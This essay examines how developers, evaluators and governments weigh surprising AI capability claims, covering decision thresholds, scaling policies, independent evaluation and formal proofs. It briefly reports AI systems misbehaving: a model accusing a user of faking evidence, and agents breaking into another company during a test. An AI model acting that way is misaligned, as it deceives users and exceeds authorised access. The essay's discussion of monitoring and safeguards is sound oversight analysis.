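Newport concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until they can verify them independently. Companies do profit from impressive claims, and Anthropic's announcement mixed a well-supported claim with a poorly supported one. But discounting a claim only means keeping the belief one had before hearing it. It is no reason to think the claim is false or that the new model is just a tuned version of the old one.

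Newport also applied the rule one-sidedly, discounting Anthropic's figures but accepting AISLE's without the same scrutiny, although AISLE is also an AI company with a product to sell. If he had discounted both companies' figures, the British institute's report would have been among the best evidence left, and it described Mythos as a step up over previous models.

It would be better to discount a claim according to how likely the company would be to make it if it were false. A company will call almost any new model a leap, so that word is very weak evidence. A count of 181 exploits against 2, on the same flaws, is stronger evidence because it is specific and because about 50 outside organisations had access to the model and might soon have contradicted it. The count still needed checking, and the later benchmarks provided much of that.

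### How false alarms feed later disbelief

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved ones. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post.

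In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's system Aristotle did solve one of the problems, number 728, and a computer checked the proof line by line. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that the AI tools had solved it more or less autonomously, after some feedback on a first attempt. As far as he and others knew, the result was new, although they found similar results with similar proofs in the literature. Solutions to several other problems followed.

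Someone who remembered October's false alarm had good reason to be suspicious in January, because a false alarm makes later true claims harder to believe, even for people who reason correctly. In the previous section's worked example, where one in ten false claims pass, a pass raised a 5% belief to 32%. If an embarrassing false alarm convinces a sceptic that half of all false claims pass, the same pass raises the belief only to 9%.

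But the adjustment should apply only to claims that could have the same fault. The October claim failed because nobody had searched the literature properly. In January, the literature search could have caught that fault, though the computer check could not, because an old proof can still be valid. After both checks, the October failure was a poor reason to reject the January result. GPT-5 had also shown a real capability in October by finding papers that the catalogue's maintainer did not know about, which was easy to overlook in the embarrassment.

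It is hard to show that the October claim caused anyone to reject the January proof. Curl is clearer evidence that people can keep dismissing results after the reason for doing so has gone. During 2025 and early 2026 the project received so many worthless AI-written reports that on 1 February it closed its bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) says in *High-Quality Chaos* that the volume and quality of reports both rose from March onwards. By November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities for the year, and all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. Yet many people still told Stenberg to ignore the "slop". He replied that almost all of the invented reports had stopped in the spring, and that ignoring real vulnerabilities because an AI had found them would leave curl's users exposed.

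Those people had been right a year earlier. A developer or government that stopped trusting a kind of evidence because of false alarms should occasionally recheck a sample of it, since otherwise it won't find out if the evidence has improved.

### AI reviewers and recent findings

Evaluators increasingly use language models to review results. These models might reject a true result because it postdates their training data. An older model with no information about Claude Mythos, for example, could mistake an accurate report about it for a fabrication.

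In a conversation with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 denied that the year was 2025 and accused him of faking the evidence. It accepted the date once he turned on its search tool.

No published study appears to have measured how often AI reviewers reject true findings for this reason. The nearest evidence comes from tests in which models receive documents that contradict what they remember. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) gave models altered documents and found that they adopted the false information more than 60% of the time, even when they had known the right answer. But they were less likely to accept a figure the further it was from what they had expected, which suggests that models would also resist a true but very surprising result. The models in that study are now old, and answering questions from a document is different from reviewing an evaluation.

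A fairly simple, direct test would be to give a model true findings from before and after its training cutoff, mixed with equally surprising false ones, and compare how often it rejects each kind. Researchers could then repeat the test with the current date in the prompt and a search tool switched on. Until someone does this, an evaluator who uses an AI reviewer should make it name a specific fault that a person can check, and should not count "this model does not exist" or "no system can do this" as a fault.

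## Deciding what to do before the result is settled

In the worked example, one pass left the evaluator 32% sure that a new model could break into a company's network unaided. That is not enough to announce that the model has the ability, because it probably doesn't. But it may be enough to keep the model off the market, because a developer that released it would be accepting a 32% chance of helping attackers. The release decision depends on this probability and on how much harm would come from releasing a dangerous model or withholding a safe one.

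### A rule for holding back

Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *C* the cost of holding it back, and *L* the loss that holding it back would avoid if the capability is real. Releasing the model loses *p* × *L* on average, and holding it back costs *C* either way. Holding back is therefore better when

p > C / L

Suppose holding the release causes a loss of 10, and releasing a model that has the capability causes a loss of 100. The developer should then hold if the probability that the model has the capability is above 10%. At 32%, releasing would lose 32 on average, compared with 10 for holding, so the developer should hold. It should also hold at 11%, even though it would then be 89% sure that the model lacked the capability.

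Nobody knows these figures precisely, but the decision may not require it. If the loss could be anywhere from 40 to 400, the threshold for holding is somewhere between 2.5% and 25%. A probability of 32% is above that whole range, so people who disagree about the loss can still agree to hold. At 10%, they would have to settle the disagreement first.

The rule assumes that holding back prevents the entire loss. If it prevents only half, the line rises to 20%. If a rival is about to release a similar model that would do 80 of the 100 in damage anyway, holding back prevents only 20, so the line rises to 50% and a 32% belief no longer justifies holding back. The rule also measures money and deaths in the same units and uses only averages, so anyone who especially wants to avoid catastrophes should draw the line lower.

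It also treats the choice as final, although waiting may produce better evidence. Suppose the developer holds the model for two weeks, at a loss of 1, while reviewers read the transcripts. With the error rates in the worked example, the reviewers have a 61% chance of finding a fault in the result, in which case the developer can release the model. Otherwise, the probability that the result is real rises to 83%, and the developer holds the model at the full loss of 10. The average loss is 1 + 0.39 × 10, or 4.9, compared with 10 for holding without a review and 32 for releasing at once.

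Waiting is less useful when the evidence will arrive too late to inform the decision. For example, Anthropic (2026) found that by the time a laboratory trial on biological risk finished, newer models had made its results out of date.

### From more tests to delay

A developer usually has options besides releasing or holding. In this invented example, the possible loss is still 100, and each response costs more than the one above it but prevents more of the loss.

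| Response | Cost | Share of the loss prevented | Best when the belief is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | 0 | 0% | Below 5% |
| Closer monitoring | 1 | 20% | 5% to 8% |
| Restricted access | 3 | 45% | 8% to 10% |
| Stronger safeguards | 6 | 75% | 10% to 16% |
| Delay | 10 | 100% | Above 16% |

More tests come before all of these. They prevent no harm by themselves, but they can move the belief into a different row.

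Monitoring can take a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much as the activity it monitors. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false.

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview by giving it to only about 50 organisations. Stronger safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, though this never works perfectly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

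Developers can delay training as well as release. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026 to improve its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision.

A developer should first respond to a doubtful result in a way it can undo. It can later release a model it held back or loosen a safeguard, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

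### Thresholds and "cannot rule out"

Developers set capability thresholds in advance and attach safeguards to them, rather than working out *C* and *L* for every result. Under Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, a model crossed one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

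OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

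Tests often can't show whether a model has reached such a threshold. Anthropic therefore required the stricter safeguards unless it had found a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold. This reverses the burden of proof, because the tests now have to show that the capability is absent.

Weak tests make it hard to rule out a capability. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has the capability, and would rule it out if that chance fell below 10%. The model then fails the test. If only 10% of capable models would fail, the chance drops to about 3%, well below the threshold. If poor elicitation makes half of all capable models fail, it drops only to 12%, which is still too high to rule the capability out.

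"Cannot rule out" names no probability, so a company could use the phrase whether it puts the chance at 2% or 40%. It also differs from what evaluators often report, which is whether they believe a model meets a threshold. METR had no robust measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol but said it did not believe the model met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Someone who saw a 15% chance that it did could honestly say the same, and 15% might be far too high a risk of a catastrophic loss.

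### Four precautionary decisions

**Claude Opus 4, May 2025.** Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on tasks related to weapons, including acquiring viruses. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold for stricter protections but applied them anyway. Classifiers, models that screen prompts and answers, blocked a narrow range of content, at first only about biological weapons. More than 100 security controls protected the model from theft. Anthropic did not apply these protections to Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released at the same time.

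In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, as High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It added extra monitoring and made refusals stricter.

Later evidence has not settled either of these cases. The laboratory trial with 153 novices used models from that summer but was too imprecise to show whether AI helped. In February 2026 Anthropic said its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. It also said those tests could not show that the risk was high.

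In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence. A High model can develop working attacks on well-defended systems, or meaningfully help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said it was planning as though each new model could reach that level. The company added safeguards against misuse and gave vetted security professionals wider access. That spring, the model's successor, GPT-5.5, completed the UK institute's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This suggests that the precaution was at most a few months early, but the evidence is indirect because GPT-5.5 was a newer model and the simulated network had no active defenders.

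**GPT-6 Astra, August 2026.** On 7 August OpenAI announced that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, extended its monitoring and arranged outside tests. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Only part of the delay was a response to Astra's scores, because OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test in July.

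The further tests took 25 days. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that benchmark's flaws were public, so it might have seen them in training. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. While attempting these tasks, it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests run by experts, Astra took over a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September.

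This was a sensible way to resolve the doubt, since a fresh set of tasks addressed the most obvious possible fault. But the threshold requires attacks on "many" protected systems, and OpenAI published expert results for one browser and one operating system, so readers have to trust OpenAI about the rest.

In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a more specialised model that it also rated Critical. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. This does not show that the model could have found the flaws without the researchers, but it makes Astra's rating more believable.

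None of the four precautions has turned out to be a false alarm, but Astra is the only case in which the developer has said that the capability was real.

### The case against acting on doubt

One objection is that precaution may never end. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. More than a year later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) promised to maintain or improve them. If models pass every quick test and no available test can show that the risk is low, developers will never be able to rule out the capability.

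A developer can set a review date and name the evidence that would lift a restriction, which partly addresses the concern that it will become permanent. Keeping the restriction can also be reasonable without new evidence about the original model, because its successors are stronger. But neither response helps if no feasible experiment could provide the evidence. The developer should then say that the safeguard is permanent and justify its drawbacks on that basis.

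Precautions can do a lot of harm. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems and tasks unrelated to security. Delaying a model's release is even more harmful. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models, which anyone can download, are on average only about four months behind closed ones. If so, withholding a capability may give defenders a few months but won't keep it from attackers for long.

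These losses should be counted in *C*, and they are a better reason to keep restrictions narrow than to have none. Anthropic let vetted organisations apply for exemptions from its biology classifiers, and OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected security customers first. Both measures reduce the lost benefits, though a capable researcher without the right connections may still have to wait.

Precaution can also weaken warnings. Suppose a company applies its "High" label to 90% of models with a given capability and 60% of models without it. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so an outsider who thought a model had a 5% chance of having the capability should raise that estimate to only about 7% after learning that it was labeled "High". Anthropic similarly reports that its own uncertainty made for a weak case when it urged other companies and governments to act.

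The remedy is to report the belief separately from the action. OpenAI did this reasonably well with Astra, saying first that it could not rule out the capability and later that the model had it. Giving a probability in August would have been better, because outsiders could then have seen how much OpenAI's belief changed over the next 25 days.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to stop, whatever its competitors did.

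Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, ended that unconditional commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own, though it has made some commitments for cases where it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. It also promised to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances, and a list of nonbinding safety goals that it would grade itself on.

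Anthropic's reasons were that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, governments had been slow to act on safety, and it could not meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, RAND had described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

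thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays an exchange about this between Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin's complaints included that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop. Amodei replied with a list of costly things that Anthropic had done for safety, including delaying Mythos. thezvi accepts that they were costly, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the company's hand.

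Anthropic's argument about rivals is arithmetically sound, because a hold that avoids less harm needs a higher probability to justify it. But every developer can make the same argument. If all of them do, they may all release, even if each would have preferred that everyone hold. A firm commitment was one way to avoid that outcome, provided that others followed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies after Anthropic published its first in September 2023. That shows companies will copy a published framework, but copying a pause would require them to give up much more.

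Without the commitment, more depends on who is in charge when a bad result arrives. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), legal experts warn that commercial demands could cloud decisions such as whether to delay a risky model. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School describes how founders and employees could together neutralise the trust that appoints most of the board if they disagreed with it about holding a model back for more tests.

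Anthropic announced its six-week training delay about ten days after the listing. The delay shows that a company can hold back without a binding rule, but Anthropic chose the length and the conditions.

### Rewriting a threshold after a result

A developer that dislikes what a threshold requires can change the threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the company launched Opus 4. A forum post, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accused the company of changing its commitments around that release. One reader asked whether Anthropic had technically kept its word, since it was treating Opus 4 as if it had crossed the threshold. A company can comply with a policy by editing it first, so when it made the edit matters as much as whether it complied with the final text.

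Policy changes are common. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

The new research threshold did not prevent an unwelcome finding. Anthropic counts it as met if the company observes AI doubling the rate of progress or expects it to. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Testing whether the new wording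 delayed the finding would require applying the old wording to the same evidence.

OpenAI also announced changes at an awkward moment, between its two statements about Astra. On 18 August it said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) described this as a rewrite. Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing definition. By November it was moving towards stricter requirements. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company had introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The company accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

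Some revisions are necessary, since a threshold that nobody can measure is of little use. A developer can make a revision credible by applying the old wording to any model it has already tested and the new wording only to later ones. It should also publish the reason for each change and keep the earlier text available. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives completed and altered safety goals with their original wording and target dates.

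Thresholds shared by several companies would be harder for any one of them to move. In December OpenAI proposed such a system, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each level, so that careful companies would not lose out commercially. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easier to define precisely than "significantly help", but it measures general ability. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they help someone attack a network or make a weapon, so developers would still need separate tests for those dangers.

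## Reporting the result and having outsiders check it

Outsiders could not check much of the basis for OpenAI's Critical rating of GPT-6 Astra. A good report on a surprising result gives readers enough detail to find faults in the result or repeat the test.

### What the report should contain

In its May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI asks evaluators to begin with the claim they are testing. That claim may be about the most a system can do, how it compares with other systems, or how well its safeguards hold, and each needs a different harness. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, support different claims, and if a report doesn't name the claim, readers can use either score to support either one.

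The first six rows of this table follow OpenAI's list. The others are additions, though the playbook covers part of the seventh.

| Item | What to state | In OpenAI's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Best performance, comparison or safeguards | Yes |
| Tasks | The skills and failures they test for | Yes |
| System | Model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards | Yes |
| Budget | Tokens, attempts, time and cost, if possible per success | Yes |
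| Elicitation | How the evaluator drew out the result | Yes |
| Validity checks | How reviewers looked for faults, and how the faults changed the score | Yes |
| Excluded runs | How many, why, and the score with them included | Partly |
| Uncertainty | The interval, and how many other tests and model versions the evaluator tried | No |
| Forecast | The number and range, who made it and when | No |
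| Open explanations | Each one still standing, and the test that would rule it out | No |
| Terms | Who paid, who chose the tasks and who could block publication | No |

Evaluators test OpenAI, and parts of its advice suit the company, such as the request to use Codex and the many warnings against scores that are too low. The playbook also exempts details that raise security or confidentiality concerns but doesn't specify who decides which ones qualify. The list is still sound, because a low score from a poor harness can mislead a government as easily as it can embarrass a developer. The bigger problem is that the list omits the forecast and the terms, which readers need to tell whether the result was surprising and who could have suppressed it.

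### One result, reported twice

Here is a good report of an invented result:

> We tested whether Model K can break into small company networks when it has a strong harness. We ran the release version, with its safeguards off, once on each of 42 tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens per task. We dropped two tasks because a file was missing. Of the other 40, the model solved 22, or 55% (95% interval: 40% to 69%). Counting the dropped tasks as failures gives 52%. We read the transcript of every apparent success and marked three, which are not among the 22, as cheating. Counting those as successes gives 63%. On 3 March, before the test, we forecast 25%, with a range of 15% to 35%. Memorisation may explain part of the gap, because 15 of the 40 tasks use published flaws. The model solved 10 of those and 12 of the other 25. We are writing new tasks to test this explanation. The networks had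 no active defenders, so we don't know how the model would do against a defended network. The developer paid for the computing time and checked this text for confidential details, but had no right to change or block our conclusions.

And here is a bad one:

> In an independent evaluation, Model K solved 63% of expert hacking tasks, two and a half times what specialists had predicted. AI can now break into corporate networks on its own.

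The 63% is a real figure from the test, but it includes successes achieved by cheating. The comparison with the forecast leaves out the forecast's range, and the last sentence does not mention the missing defenders. A sceptic could write an equally bad version by quoting only the 48% on the unpublished tasks and attributing everything else to memorisation.

### Strong scores as evidence of safety

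OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were criticized in 2025 for reporting strong scores on dangerous tasks and then calling the models safe enough, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. On three of four biology tests, OpenAI's models matched or clearly beat human experts, and o3 was approaching the ceiling on the fourth. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but did not say which score would have shown that they already could. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with no human scores to compare them with.

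The critics also suspected weak elicitation, and they had some reason to. When other researchers redid some of Meta's hacking tests, success on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company allowed for several attempts.

A model can score well on a test and still be safe if the test is much easier than the real task. The developer then has to say that the test is easier, and ideally name a harder one that the model fails.

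Anthropic and OpenAI have since answered part of the criticism, mostly by dropping the reassuring conclusion, Anthropic for biology and OpenAI for Astra. Elicitation is also easier to check, because OpenAI now gives outside evaluators guidance on getting the best performance from its models and, where they need it to assess deception, access to the models' reasoning. But when OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, it did not say what result would have let it rule one out.

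### What makes a check independent

An evaluator's independence depends on what they can see, who pays them, who chooses the questions and who can stop publication. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

METR used its own tasks to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol and had good access. OpenAI gave it the final model and a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), along with the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post.

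According to METR, it and OpenAI understood informally that this review was to check for confidential information, not to approve conclusions about risk. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, and it was free to publish anything that relied only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

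That right matters even if OpenAI never used it. METR based its reassuring conclusion about Sol partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. If those scores had been private and alarming, OpenAI could have kept METR's conclusion from the public.

A veto can also distort the public record even when every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators find a serious problem in 20 of 100 models, and developers block half of those 20 reports. The public then sees 80 reassuring reports and 10 warnings, so serious problems appear to affect 11% of tested models instead of 20%. A contract could prevent this by letting the evaluator publish every conclusion with confidential details removed, or at least disclose that the developer blocked a report.

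### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that o3 had scored over 25% on Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Every other model had scored below 2%.

OpenAI, which made the model, had also commissioned and owned FrontierMath's 300 core problems, and it could see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* concedes that Epoch had not communicated this clearly enough, but says Epoch was free to test any model and publish the results. Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, quotes Epoch's Glazer, who personally believed that OpenAI had not trained on the problems but could not vouch for the score until Epoch had run its own evaluation.

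Epoch published its result on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. The released o3 scored about 10%. On 300 problems the margin due to chance would be about 3.4 points, so bad luck can't explain the difference, but several other things could:

- **Computing power.** BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* says the December figure probably came from a version of o3 with more computing power behind it than the released one.
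- **Harness.** Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful one, in a statement that Gizmo Tech Guru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reprints.
- **Questions.** Epoch used an updated release of the benchmark.

OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's. The company had published both numbers and promoted the higher one.

Epoch's check showed that the public model did not score 25%, as had been expected. It did not show that OpenAI had invented the 25%, or that o3 couldn't reach it with enough computing power. To find out how much each cause contributed, Epoch would have had to run the December version in OpenAI's harness on the new questions, which only OpenAI could have made possible. Comparing scores on the holdout set with scores on the other problems would also have helped show whether OpenAI's access to the answers had inflated the result.

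### OpenAI's mathematics claims

Outsiders can check a proof without access to the model that wrote it. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced a proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. The paper came with a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results.

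OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts less than a day later. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 others. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

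By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean versions, according to the repository figures that Infobae cites. In October, Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) had counted Lean versions for only 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The figures could both be right, because the first counts results and the second counts manuscripts, and OpenAI had said it would keep adding Lean versions. But the 42% figure does not show that about 300 papers are verified.

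Experts haven't read all 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals don't establish that the error rate is very low. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field; seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

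### What a formal proof settles

| Question | Does a Lean proof settle it? |
|---|---|
| Is the theorem, as written in Lean, true? | Yes, if the code compiles with no skipped steps or extra axioms |
| Is it the theorem in the announcement? | No, a person has to compare them |
| Is the argument in the written paper correct? | No, the Lean proof may use a different one |
| Is the result new, and whose idea was it? | No |
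| Did the model work alone, and how often does it fail? | No |

The third row is the least obvious. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate it with school algebra. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. It factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version, ChatGPT produced a correct proof with the right factors. The code compiled, although the written proof was still wrong.

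They found similar mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof. The paper states that bounding the first *m* derivatives of one function requires bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The Lean code requires *m* + 5, so its result is weaker. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound from the paper's, using a different argument.

Bastounis and his co-authors don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The theorem is therefore much better supported than the paper, which still needs ordinary peer review. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it.

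A dispute about Yang–Mills theory, which underpins particle physics, concerns the second row of the table. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists mathematically, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. It gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists, who kept it private for about a month. They released the Lean code first, and Peter Woit of Columbia University objected in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the code establishes only a weak form of existence. The official problem statement accepts that form only if the proof also establishes further properties, and Woit says this one does not. He adds in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments of this part of the work mainly compare the code with the written claims. A proof could pass that check and still not answer the prize question. Woit is a hostile critic,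 but experts can test his objection against the problem statement without trusting him or OpenAI.

The checks were broader when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that two Lean organisations confirmed that the code compiled, stated the hypothesis correctly and proved it. They also ran independent proof-checking programs on it. These checks cover the first two rows. There is still no readable explanation of the argument, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize, also requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

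### What the proofs show about the model

A correct proof doesn't show how capable the model is in general. According to thezvi, OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt and with an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. If each of the 372 groups counts as one success, the model succeeded about 9% of the time, though this figure is rough because some of the results are partial solutions. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would help others work out what kinds of problem the model can't solve.

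Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory panel of mathematicians, set up by OpenAI, urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning and an average for computing power. It did not release the prompts or the computing time for each problem, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Sutherland says people should treat claims that a single agent solved these problems in a single attempt as unverified until they can replicate them with the model. Because that requires access to the model, outsiders depend on OpenAI's cooperation as much as Epoch did with o3.

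The origin of the Navier–Stokes proof is also in dispute. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem themselves, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. If they were right, the proof would be much weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself, though the theorem would still be true.

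## What governments can do with a surprising report

On 7 April 2026 the chief executives of several of the largest American banks went to the Treasury to hear about the risks of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that day. Two weeks later the Treasury was still negotiating for access to the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The first evidence of a new capability usually comes from the company that built the system. Bengio and colleagues point out that the company knows what data it trained the model on, which safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but governments often know none of this. A government can't easily build its own copy to find out, because a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold each year, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by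 2027.

### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must choose between acting early on weak evidence and acting late on strong evidence. Waiting is risky because the best systems improve from month to month, while major laws take years to write and apply.

Governments that act early can write rules that later advances make less useful, as happened with rules based on training compute. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's law applies above 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them compute for longer while they answer, and neither threshold includes that computation. A model just below either threshold may now be more capable than an older model above it.

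The dilemma is worst for measures that are expensive and hard to reverse. Under the rule for holding back a release, a step that costs a hundredth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 1%. Officials can take inexpensive steps like this based only on a company's claim, and wait for better evidence before taking expensive ones that are hard to reverse.

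Legal standards can make it harder for governments to act on a surprising report. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to a proposed rule for US bank examiners. On her reading, they could act on a weakness in a bank's cyber defences only if it was "likely", not just plausible, that an incident could materially harm the bank's finances. Suppose a flaw has a 10% chance of costing a bank $1 billion, and fixing it costs $5 million. The fix would save $95 million on average, but examiners could not demand it because the harm isn't likely. Requiring only plausible harm has a drawback too, because examiners could then act on almost any weakness.

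### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

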